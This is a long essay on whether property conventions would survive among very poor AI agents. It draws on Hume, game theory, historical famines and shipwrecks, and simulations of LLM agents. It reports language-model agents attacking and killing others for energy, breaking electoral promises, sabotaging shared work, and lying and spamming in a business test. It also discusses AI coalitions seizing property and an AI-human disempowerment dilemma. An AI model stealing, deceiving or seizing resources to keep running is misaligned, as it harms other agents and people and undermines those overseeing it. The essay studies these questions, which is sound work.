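In De Courson and Nettle's model, stealing gains an agent nothing on average. But an agent suffers a large loss of fitness whenever its resources are below zero, the level they call the desperation threshold. For an agent at −4, only a successful theft can bring it back above zero in one step. If the theft fails, the agent is below zero anyway, so doubling the punishment changes its decision very little. Raising the chance of punishment has somewhat more effect, but stealing is still the best choice for a sufficiently desperate agent even if nine attempts in ten fail.

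Agents above the threshold mostly don't steal. They cooperate if they expect at least 83% of groups to be free of exploiters, and otherwise they mostly work alone. De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 agents with average resources of 5.5. When the standard deviation of resources was 3, cooperation spread to almost everyone and lifted nearly all the poor above the threshold. When it was 4, cooperation disappeared within a few steps and never returned. If resources followed a normal distribution, about 3% of agents started below the threshold of zero when the standard deviation was 3, and about 8% when it was 4. De Courson and Nettle report that cooperation collapses if about a tenth of the population exploits others in the first round.

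So cooperation can end long before a society meets the condition for Hume's exception, which is that most of its members are desperate. The comfortable agents stop dealing with strangers and keep what they have, rather than stealing from one another. They can do this in the model because nobody can rob an agent working alone.

Very severe punishment can cause a collapse in populations that would otherwise have avoided it, because one failed theft leaves an agent with so little that it has to keep stealing. Reducing inequality works better. When De Courson and Nettle did this after 16 steps, a population without cooperation recovered. The remedy would be weaker in a Malthusian state, where average resources are close to the threshold. If the average were 1 and the standard deviation 3, about 37% of agents would start below zero. Equal shares would raise those agents above zero, but a shock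 that hit everyone could still push the whole population below it.

The model has no reputations, relatives or lasting relationships. De Courson and Nettle don't claim that desperation thresholds are common in real life. The experiments in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* supported most of the model's predictions, but tended to count against its prediction that desperate people would ignore the size of the punishment. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* extends the model to violence, which agents use to show that they are too tough to rob.

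### Is scarcity the right test?

These models suggest that the amount of resources doesn't by itself determine whether agents will respect property. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, argues more generally that the usual circumstances of justice, including moderate scarcity, are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. They aren't sufficient because they can all hold where there is no justice between the parties, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma or Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where people live in constant danger of attack.

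Vanderschraaf proposes two other conditions. First, the parties must have several stable ways to deal with each other, each of which gives at least one of them less than her best result. Second, it must be common knowledge that everyone is rational and is following one of these in which nobody gets her best result. He wants these conditions to reflect the idea that justice requires everyone to give something up.

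The two agents with their stores of credit can roughly meet these conditions if they have more than an even chance of meeting again. Mutual respect and mutual raiding are then both stable, and agents that respect property accept 3 when raiding might have got them 5. If they are unlikely to meet again, mutual respect isn't stable, however rich they are. In the lifeboat with six rations, a passenger who loses the draw does better by grabbing food than by starving, so a fair lottery isn't stable unless something makes the losers abide by it.

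Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice* (2018) addresses the complaint that Hume's theory leaves out people with nothing to offer, whom Vanderschraaf calls the vulnerable. Sugden replies that others still owe them duties of humanity, and he sees no reason to think these duties are weaker than duties of justice. In the *Treatise*, for example, Hume says that a rich man is morally obliged to share some of what he doesn't need with people in need.

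The disagreement involves a game that Sugden based on workers who used to take up collections for sick colleagues. In each round, one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who refuses gets no help until he has contributed again. Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution costs 1 and is worth 5 to the sick worker. Contributing pays if the chance of another round is at least 22%.

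Now suppose that some of the ten can never contribute but always get help when sick. If five can't contribute, contributing is still in the others' interest when the chance of another round is at least 48%. With seven, the chance must be at least 91%, and with eight, contributing is never in their interest. Vanderschraaf takes results like these to show that help for the vulnerable can be part of justice as mutual advantage. Sugden thinks the able workers gain nothing from the vulnerable and include them out of humanity, although self-interest can sustain the rule once everyone follows it.

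AI agents in storage, or too poor to pay into an insurance pool, would be vulnerable in this sense. A pool could support them even if they were the majority, but its paying members would need to be very confident that it would last. A slump increases the number of agents who can't pay and could also weaken that confidence.

### What is different about AI agents?

Hanson expected most em workers to be copies that end after one shift. Such a copy will probably never meet its neighbour again, so it has little reason of its own to respect the neighbour's property. The neighbour could give it a reason by holding all copies of an agent responsible for what any of them does, since other copies will probably meet the neighbour later. This would work only if the neighbour could recognise the copies and each copy, or its owner, cared how the other copies were treated. It would also punish many copies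 for a theft they had no part in.

If agents care about their copies, they have no reason to steal within a family when the thief and the victim want the same thing and are equally able to bring it about. Moving resources between them gains nothing, and any fight is a loss to both. But caring about copies could make theft from other families more common. Shutting down one raider from a family of a thousand destroys very little that the family cares about, so a threat that would deter a solitary agent may not deter the raider. The family might also fight more effectively than Hausken's groups, because its members would be less tempted to leave the fighting to others.

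An AI agent also need not value its own future, and one that doesn't gains nothing by stealing to survive. Developers could still unintentionally give it a reason to survive by assigning it a task, because an agent usually has to keep running to finish one. That reason is weaker if another copy can finish the task. Eswaran and Neary argue that natural selection gave humans a sense of ownership before there were laws, by making a person who had worked on an object value it more than an interloper did. AI agents would have to get such a sense from their training.

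The survival threshold also depends partly on how agents are designed. An agent that can run at a thousandth of its normal speed, or trust someone to store and later restart it, loses much less when it can't pay. If this raised its chance of surviving without stealing from 10% to 60%, the agent in the earlier example would have no reason to steal.

Perhaps the greatest difference is that AI agents might be able to bind themselves in advance. Suppose two agents need a block of computing time that only one can use. An agent has a 60% chance of surviving with it and a 10% chance without it. If they fight, each is equally likely to win, but the damage leaves the winner with a 40% chance of surviving and the loser with none. Fighting therefore gives each agent a 20% chance, while a fair lottery gives each 35%, so both should prefer the lottery beforehand. But whichever agent loses the lottery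 would then rather fight, since fighting raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 20%.

A human who loses the draw can change his mind and fight for the block. An AI agent might be able to prevent itself from doing this by giving a program control over the block before the draw. The other agent would have to check that the program made fighting impossible, and both would have to agree before either knew who would lose. An agent that already knew it would get nothing would have no reason to join. It might use the same kind of program to threaten to destroy the block unless the others gave it a share.

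## What have people and AI agents done when resources ran short?

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen described many starving people who did not take food that belonged to others, though Hume thought it obvious that they would. Around three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, some of them in front of well-stocked shops that the state was guarding. By Sen's figures, Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, although some historians think the harvest was worse than he believed.

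Sen explained such famines by people's entitlements, meaning everything they can legally get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. Suppose a village barber's daily takings buy four kilograms of rice. If the price of rice doubles and he loses half his customers, his takings buy only one kilogram, even if the harvest was normal. The shop still has rice, but he can't legally take it. His position is much like that of the agents that stopped on the owned site while the owner still had a surplus.

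The Bengal famine didn't meet Hume's condition, because most people survived and the government still worked. It still counts against the simpler idea that desperate hunger alone makes people ignore ownership. But the starving may have held back because they were too weak or too scattered to storm a shop, or because they feared the police, rather than out of respect for property.

### Theft while the courts stay open

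Poorer people do sometimes steal more. Between 1863 and 1890, an insect called phylloxera destroyed about 40% of French vineyards, reaching different areas at different times. Bignon, Caroli and Galbiati (2017), in *Stealing to Survive?*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of lost income from everything else that was changing in France. From local records covering 1826 to 1936, they estimate that the disease caused a substantial rise in property crime and a significant fall in violent crime. (Less wine may have meant fewer drunken fights.)

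Theft can rise without property collapsing. Property has collapsed when people no longer expect others to leave their goods alone, so that taking things stops counting as an offence. French officials kept recording theft as a crime throughout the crisis, which is why the figures exist. The wine regions had also lost a source of income rather than their whole food supply, so their situation was far from the famine Hume described. Because the comparison is between places, it can't show whether the ruined growers themselves stole.

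Scarcity may also make people more willing to harm others when they gain nothing by it. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues ran a money game with herders in Namibia, some from areas with good grazing and some from areas with scarce grazing. Each herder could give up a little money to destroy some of an anonymous partner's. Herders from the areas with scarce grazing did this more often, though they weren't starving. If the result holds elsewhere, long poverty could weaken respect for other people's goods well before any emergency, through spite rather than need. This would apply to AI agents at subsistence only if they had something like spite.

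### Who gets off a sinking ship?

Shipwrecks come closer to Hume's condition, because most of the people aboard may be about to die. *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2010) compared the passengers of the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* by age, sex and ticket class. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, the *Titanic* took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, and 31.3% of the 2,207 people aboard survived. The *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915, sank in 18 minutes, and 38.5% of the 1,949 people aboard survived.

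The rule of "women and children first" seems to have held on the *Titanic*, but on the *Lusitania* fit young men got to the lifeboats ahead of them. Torgler told Science News that the key was time, because people act on instinct in the first minutes and social norms need longer to take hold. If he is right, a rule can survive an emergency in which two thirds of the people die, as long as the emergency unfolds slowly enough.

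Two ships are a small sample. *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 disasters involving more than 15,000 people, in which 17.8% of the women survived, compared with 34.5% of the men. When the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 of the 989 people aboard, 5.4% of the women and 22% of the men survived. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" describes such disasters best. In the working paper behind the article, they found no link between how long a disaster lasted and how far people followed norms, which counts against Torgler's explanation. They also found that a captain had the power to enforce norms.

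Survival rates are only indirect evidence of what anyone did. Men may have survived more often because they were stronger swimmers or nearer the deck, not because they pushed women aside. Places in a lifeboat also don't belong to particular passengers, so a man who takes one out of turn breaks a rule about who goes first rather than a rule of property. The ships do suggest that somebody with authority, such as the captain Hume leaves out of his shipwreck example, can keep a rule in force while most of the people subject to it are dying.

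### The Ik

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied the Ik, who live in the mountains of Uganda, in the 1960s. According to Sapiens, his famous book *The Mountain People* (1972) described families leaving young children to starve and people snatching food from the old. Turnbull thought the Ik had a culture of selfishness.

*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) attributes the selfishness that Colin Turnbull saw among the Ik to a severe famine. Townsend went to live with the Ik in 2016, and the team found them about as generous as a comparison group of more than 20,000 people, mostly in Western countries. The team concludes, in a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, that conventions of generosity can collapse under extreme stress and "completely re-emerge within 50 years".

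The Ik case fits Hume's word "suspended" rather well, since the conventions came back. But it concerns generosity more than property. Refusing to share a last meal breaks no rule of property, so only the people who snatched food had broken one. Turnbull's reports of snatching are the closest evidence here to what Hume predicted, but they rest largely on his own observations, and his conclusion about Ik culture was probably wrong. The two sets of observations are about half a century apart, so we can't tell from them whether the Ik recovered after one good harvest or only when a new generation had grown up.

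### Attack and share

Researchers can put artificial agents into conditions that nobody would impose on people. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of simple agents to collect apples in a video game. Each agent could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while, and the agents learned to do this more when apples were scarce. They had no verbal instructions and had never read human writing, so the game's incentives are enough to explain the attacks. But the apples belonged to nobody until an agent picked them, and the game had no rule against attacking.

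Agents built on large language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about hunger, theft and murder. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two such agents side by side in a simulated world with no food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, lost at least one unit every step, and died when its energy ran out. Each could share energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy. In a second version, the prompt also told the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

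| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one when it was told about the game. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so even the most striking result is shaky. (The models are also well behind those of late 2026.)

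There was nothing else to eat in this world, so taking the other agent's energy could extend a life by at most 20 steps. But an agent could see only the cells around it, and may have attacked to gain time to look for food farther away. One GPT-4o agent apologised before attacking, saying it needed energy to survive. Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. That is plausible, but the prompt also contributed. It told the agents that they "can attack and kill other agents" to get energy, and mentioned no owner, law or penalty. The agents had never shared a convention of property, so those that attacked weren't abandoning one.

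In another of their experiments, agents running on GPT-4o-mini had plenty of energy and no instruction to reproduce, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most reproduced when they had close to 150 units of energy, the amount needed to produce an offspring, but a minority saved up more first. Here too, the prompt listed reproduction among the few things an agent could do.

AI agents can also behave badly without a shortage. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tested language models in a simulation with scarce, moderate and abundant resources, giving every agent the same neutral prompt. It reports that some models committed almost no ethical transgressions, while others committed up to 36 in a single simulation even when resources were abundant. An experimenter who tested only the worst model under scarcity might wrongly blame scarcity for its behaviour.

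### Poor agents with secure property

Some simulations make theft impossible, which shows what very poor agents do when their property is safe. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. It could earn energy by solving one of three cybersecurity problems offered each day. The software kept the accounts, so an agent could get energy from another only if the other chose to transfer it.

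These agents were far poorer than a Malthusian wage would make them. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, they earned 944 units in total, while their daily charges and model calls cost about 3,840. They therefore earned roughly a quarter of their running cost and lived on their starting balance. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

Even so, they made loans and gifts. Agents in the main experiment made 86 transfers, and 34 of these went to agents that didn't have enough to pay the next daily charge. In 30 of those 34 cases, the recipient was still running after the charge. The sums were small, about 135 units in all, and in two of the worlds nobody transferred anything. Hume expected self-preservation to take over in conditions like these, but some agents still helped others keep running for another day.

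Zhang and Shang also tested whether the agents were responding to words or to real consequences. When they deleted the instruction to survive, the number of life-saving transfers hardly changed. When they kept the energy figures but removed their effect, so that no agent could run out, transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, though the agents still competed for paid work.

Agents could hurt one another through that competition. In some worlds they elected an agent to assign the day's problems, and the winner tended to take more of them than the holder of the same office received when problems were assigned at random. One candidate promised another agent a problem in return for its vote, won, and gave all three to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Across all 24 worlds, agents made 54 such promises. They kept 15 and clearly broke 2, and the rest never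 met all the conditions for a verdict. Agents' balances were secure, but control over work still affected who could earn, and it did some of the damage that theft might have done.

Whether AI agents share can depend more on the goal in their prompt than on how little they have. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) gave five small language models an energy budget. The models used energy with every word they generated and earned more by answering exam questions. When the prompt told each model to maximise its own energy, none donated anything, and the two largest models always ran out. When it told them to maximise the group's total, one of the smaller models spent 29% of its turns donating and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

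In a further test, any model could spend 10 units to make one of the day's jobs worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times, and only when its goal was its own energy. Sabotage gave it nothing directly, so this is weak evidence about whether it would have stolen.

### A lake that can feed four

Unlike these simulated worlds, the one in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) has laws that the agents can change. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity.

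In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56. If the agents catch 28, the remaining 28 doubles back to 56, so the lake can feed four agents indefinitely. Equal division among five, which Hume thought blameless in a famine, destroys the food supply. If all five take just what they need, they catch 35, and the lake recovers only to 42. After another catch of 35, it recovers to 14, enough to feed two agents in the third round.

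The agents could write laws as short computer programs and adopt them by majority vote. A law could cap catches, move savings between members or expel someone. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, using eight models.

| | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Enough for five, with no slack | 5% | 5% |
| Enough for four | 0% | 2.5% |

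The improvement with plentiful fish is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for testing several effects at once. In the harshest lake, an average of 0.45 out of five agents survived, with or without laws, although a well-managed lake could have fed four. So a shortage of food for one agent usually killed nearly all five. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports the opposite failure in a similar simulation, where groups prompted to be altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved while protecting the resource.

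Rehm's agents were much more willing to redistribute property than to expel members. Across all three lakes, about 23% of proposals for welfare payments passed, compared with 1.6% of proposals that showed voters who would be expelled. On the harshest lake, only one proposal to expel several members passed. It removed four agents at once, including the one that wrote it, and three of the four voted for it. Their community was the only one with laws that avoided starvation on that lake.

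Reserves made expulsion almost unnecessary for avoiding starvation. When Rehm gave the communities a treasury of 100 units, 11 of the 40 finished without starvation, and 10 of those kept all five members. This resembles Hume's government opening the granaries, since agents had to pass a law before anyone could use the treasury. But members starved in most communities, even though the treasury held enough to save everyone if they fished carefully, which would have kept the shortfall to 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game.

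The agents' willingness to make sacrifices depended heavily on how Rehm put the question. In a separate test, he showed the models the same law expelling a named agent each time, but varied a short note on the ballot. In the harshest lake, 34% accepted their own expulsion when there was no note. This rose to 91% when he added a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when he added one instructing them to act in their own interest. A note that only explained the shortage of fish had little effect.

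Other notes concerned expelling another agent. Averaged over all three lakes, telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive reduced support for expulsion by 10 percentage points. Telling them that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. Hume expected strict rules to yield to necessity, but here the procedural requirements reduced support more than the prospect of a death did. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing about fair trials. Because one sentence can shift support this much, these results aren't a firm basis for predicting what agents would do in a real emergency.

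It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a group of agents has a convention. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that in many experiments, researchers treat matching behaviour as proof of a shared norm without measuring what agents expect of one another. An agent that leaves its neighbour's energy alone may expect the same in return, or may never have considered taking it. Only the agent that expects the same in return has a convention of property in Hume's sense, and the two could behave very differently after the first theft.

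The groups are also tiny. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that economic experiments with language models often involve only two agents in a market with fixed rules. In a group of five, agents can watch one another, and each has a large effect on the result. Neither would be true in a population of a million, and agents would be much more tempted to leave restraint to others.

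### Agents that pay their own way

A few AI agents outside the laboratory now have to cover their own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists these costs as model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only just covers them is at subsistence.

The largest group of AI agents facing scarcity seems to be on iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026 and lets users create AI characters with a limited computing budget. Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek news report, puts the number of active agents at about 80,000. An agent whose budget runs out becomes inactive until somebody adds money. Many agents have been emailing researchers to ask for paid work. One called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin on 9 September, offering portraits and online research, and said it could afford to keep running for about two and a half more months.

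After Shevlin posted the email, one reader offered Pip a job worth $20 and another gave it $50 to describe what being an AI agent was like. Conor Bronsdon also read about Pip, got in touch and bought an essay (Bronsdon 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*). These customers paid largely for the novelty, which can hardly support 80,000 agents for long. The platform was also designed to make agents look for work, since iLands gives them financial incentives and tells them to find ways of earning computing time. So the emails don't show that an agent wants to survive for its own sake.

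Automaton, which its creator announced in February 2026, also lets agents copy themselves. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, each agent pays its costs from a cryptocurrency wallet, stops when the wallet is empty, and may use its profits to fund a copy with its own wallet. This implements step 2 of the argument in software. Agents can fund copies only if they make a profit, and the article reports no results.

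Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had a working phone app, a bank account and 24 hours to make the business grow. The company gave it unlimited free computing, but it brought in no new revenue and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs also says that the agent lied and sent spam. Its prompt told it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It had no running costs to pay, so it didn't lie or send spam to stay alive.

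None of these accounts describes an agent stealing computing time from another agent to keep running. This is only weakly reassuring, because most of the agents had people ready to help, and few ran alongside other agents that had anything worth taking. In *OpenLife* (2026), for example, six agents are supposed to earn what they need to keep running, but the researchers opened accounts for them and repaired their failures. These agents also depend on people to keep whatever they earn secure. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that a host can shut down an agent no matter how much money the agent has.

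## What rules of property could hold in a crowded population of AI agents?

According to step 7 of the argument, the rules of property lapse among very poor AI agents. As of late 2026, AI agents own nothing in law, so there are few such rules among them to lapse. Companies own the chips, and Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are themselves the property of the companies that create them.

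Lawmakers in several American states are trying to keep AI from gaining legal personhood or owning property. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill before the Missouri Senate in March 2026 would declare that AI can't own property or serve as a manager or director of a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 stating that AI is not a person.

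An AI agent can possess money without owning it. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib imagines OpenAI's chief executive emptying a future model's cryptocurrency wallet. The law wouldn't forbid this, because by default the coins would already belong to the executive.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way for AI agents to manage property without becoming legal persons. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Only agents with the A-corp's digital certificate could act for it, so the agents in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) objects to giving AI systems legal personhood because humans could hide behind "synthetic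 fronts", and because software already makes trades for people. A-corps partly meet the first objection by requiring identifiable human owners. The Missouri bill would probably rule out A-corps because AI agents would manage them.

Under present law, if one company's agent takes computing time from another company's agent, the dispute is between the companies, which are far above subsistence. They also have reason to prevent such thefts. Since January 2026, California defendants who developed or used an AI system have been unable to escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

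### Switching off the hungry

A starving man in Hume's besieged city grows more desperate over weeks, and for most of that time he is still strong enough to break into a bakery. An agent that rents its computing has no such period after its money runs out, because the host stops running it.

An agent is dangerous before its credit runs out. With three days of credit left, it may know that it is about to stop and still have time to steal. The host can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent connects to and by pausing it for an hour if it behaves suspiciously. An innocent agent would lose an hour of work, and human police have no way to stop a suspect with so little harm.

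In the slump on the owned site, the host could therefore stop 510,000 agents without any of them breaking in anywhere, and property would survive in the sense that nobody took anything. This wouldn't settle whether the agents had a duty to leave the owner's surplus alone, just as a strong lock on a granary doesn't show that hungry people have no right to the grain.

Control of hardware protects property less well when the agents control it. An agent that owns its chips may still depend on a landlord and a power company, either of which can shut it down. If it also has its own building and solar panels, nobody can. It could lose all its income and keep running for months, until a part failed that it couldn't afford to replace. During those months it would be in much the same position as the man in the city, with time to act and a growing reason to do so.

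The other failure is a fight among the owners. A host can switch off only its own machines, so it can't stop a rival from sending agents to attack them. Its power over its tenants also doesn't protect them from the host itself, which could keep their money and delete them. Respect for property is easier to sustain among owners than among agents, because owners are fewer and richer and expect to meet again. But the case for property among the agents themselves has to rest on something other than a host's power to switch them off.

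### Shared law without shared values

In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson supports his advice to put shared law before shared values. He argues that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. Each side must understand the other's language and know what behaviour to expect, but otherwise these methods depend much more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on sympathy. He recommends using the same institutions to settle disputes among robots as between robots and humans, and having the two groups live intermingled so that many alliances include both.

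This is promising for AI agents, which may be easier to monitor than people. But Hanson's law has to deter agents that have nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening a misaligned AI with punishment adds no deterrence if it already expects its owner to shut it down. An agent about to run out of money is in the same position, as in the earlier example of stealing to get past the survival threshold. Hanson notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses couldn't earn enough to live on. He thinks modest savings and secure property rights could protect people's descendants from a similar fate, but a new copy at subsistence has no savings for the law to protect.

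Law doesn't need to benefit everyone it restrains, though. Suppose no single agent is stronger than all the others together, and agents committed to helping the victim of any theft hold most of the power. A strong agent that robs a weak one then has to fight the whole group. It would need to persuade most of that group to change sides at once, and anyone it approached could report it. Even a creature too weak to make others feel its resentment, which Hume thought could hold no property, would be safe while these conditions lasted.

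Whether property rules hold therefore depends on how much force the agents with something to protect can pay for, rather than on how many agents are poor. On the owned site in a normal year, the owner receives a million units of rent. Leaving aside the site's limited power supply, it could spend a fifth of that to hire 100,000 guards at 2 units each, twice their running cost. The guards would be poor agents too, but each would have a well-paid job to lose. Under open access there is no rent, so agents with nothing to spare would have to pay the guards.

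### Fear of the precedent

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People would stop working and investing, leaving little for the thieves to buy. He argues that AI agents who owned property would have the same reason to respect the property of others, even when the owner was too weak to resist and had nothing to sell.

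The argument depends heavily on what the owners expect to happen next. Suppose 100 agents own 1 unit each, 60 of them seize everything from the other 40, and the fight destroys a fifth of the total. The 60 winners share 80 units, or 1.33 each. Now suppose the winners later split in the same way, and all of them are equally likely to be on the losing side.

| Number of seizures | Chance that a first-round winner still owns anything | Its expected holdings |
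|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.85 |

An agent that cares only about its expected holdings gains by joining the first seizure if it expects at most one more seizure, and loses if it expects two more. An agent near the survival threshold might refuse even if it expected only one more, because it would run a 40% risk of losing everything.

A coalition can therefore seize property fairly safely if its members are confident they won't turn on one another. Assadi describes three cases in which this might happen: a single AI becomes more powerful than everyone else, some AIs become far better at coordinating than the rest, or AIs respect only one another's property. He doubts that different AIs would coordinate perfectly, because even rational parties may hide what they can do or be unable to commit to a promise.

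Those obstacles may be smaller within a family of copies. Suppose 60% of agents are copies of one model and want the same things. They could rob the other 40% and have much less reason to fear that some of them would be robbed next, because the model's name marks an obvious place to stop. A population of many families, none close to a majority, would be safer. So would one where agents from different families co-owned businesses, since a seizure would then hurt some members of every family.

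A more basic difficulty in the Malthusian state is that fear of expropriation can restrain only agents that own something, and at subsistence most may own nothing. If 10 of the 100 agents owned everything, the other 90 would have no property to lose by setting a precedent for expropriation. Giving each agent a small stake would help, but copying can dilute it. An agent that starts with enough savings to run for two years, and shares them equally with each copy, has only enough left for about 17 hours after ten rounds of doubling.

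### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein start from a conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. Each side can either try to disempower the other permanently or leave it alone. The numbers they assign to the outcomes are illustrative.

| One side's payoff | If the other attacks | If the other doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| It doesn't attack | 0 | 3,000 |

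This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. They can't solve this by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own what they earn and sue for harm. A human might sell an AI computing time in return for help with a vaccine. Such a trade is worth 3 to each side if both perform. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and the other gets 0, so nobody trades. If a court can award compensation, cheating leaves both sides with 2 after legal costs, so neither has a reason to cheat.

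Each trade earns each side only 3, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a single attack. Trade therefore gives the two sides a peaceful option that can last, but it does not guarantee that they will choose it, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack.

This calculation weights a trade years from now the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But more trades may not be enough if trade could end at any time. If the chance of another trade after each one is w, the expected total is 3 ÷ (1 − w), which reaches 5,000 only if w is at least 99.94%. Below that, no number of possible future trades outweighs the attack.

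Poor agents might fail this test. An agent that trades once a day and has a 5% chance of stopping each month can expect a total of only about 1,760. If it traded every hour and still gained 3 each time, the total would be about 42,000, but such frequent trades would probably be worth less. But poor agents also have less worth taking. If a successful attack on one brought only as much as 30 trades, w would need to be just 96.7%.

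Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. There has been less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The second result may support Assadi's argument about ownership as much as the argument about trade. In neither case could one side easily have destroyed the other, and in Filan's interview Salib agrees that the model doesn't apply to a side that is sure to win with little loss.

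Courts must also be cheap enough to use. Filan mentions that his phone was stolen in Britain and that getting it back would cost more than the phone. Poor agents would mostly make small trades, so they would need a way to settle disputes that is much cheaper than a human lawsuit. Reputation would help, but Salib thinks it works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and a population of a million copies is not a small community.

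### What if an agent has nothing to sell?

Trade protects an agent only if others want what it can offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to offer even after AI surpassed them at every task. In their analogy, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500. An AI system short of chips might similarly hire humans, who don't need chips to live.

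They concede that this fails if the weaker party also uses up the scarce resource. If energy limits the AI systems, they may do better to take the humans' energy and let them starve. Competing for the same resource is the normal case among AI agents, since they all need chips and electricity.

Suppose an old agent owns a chip and produces 10 units a day with it, and a newer agent could produce 20. The newer agent could rent the chip for 12 units a day, and both would gain. But if taking the chip used up the equivalent of only 5 units a day, the newer agent would keep 15 by stealing and 8 by renting. It wouldn't lose any future business, because the old agent had only the chip to offer. So if the two were alone, trade would not protect the old agent.

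In a large population, other agents may punish theft. A thief's loss from robbing an obsolete agent may then rise from 5 to 50, even though the obsolete agent is no stronger. Agents with different skills have a direct reason to respect one another's property, because they can trade. An obsolete agent has to rely on law and on other owners' fear that taking its property would set a precedent. Identical copies competing for the same work are in a similar position until they learn different things.

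Human owners would be in the old agent's position if their labour became worthless. Assadi thinks they could live on their investments if humans and AI agents held property under the same law, because the agents would fear that seizures could spread to their own property. A law that gave property only to humans might be dangerous for them, since agents could seize human property and stop at the boundary between humans and AIs. Assadi notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. Giving AI agents the right to own property would not remove the danger if most of them remained too poor to own any, and humans would still hold the energy and land they need, which the agents would lack.

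### Rules made for shortage

Ordinary property rules would be easier to keep if other rules stopped agents from becoming desperate. Here are four possible rules, with figures from the worked example, in which an agent costs 1 unit a year to run and savings earn 5%.

| Rule | Cost | Effect of more copying |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy starts with a reserve of four months' running cost | 0.017 a year in lost interest | None, because each copy brings its own reserve |
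| Agents insure one another against losing work | 5.3% of running cost while working | Idle copies raise the premium |
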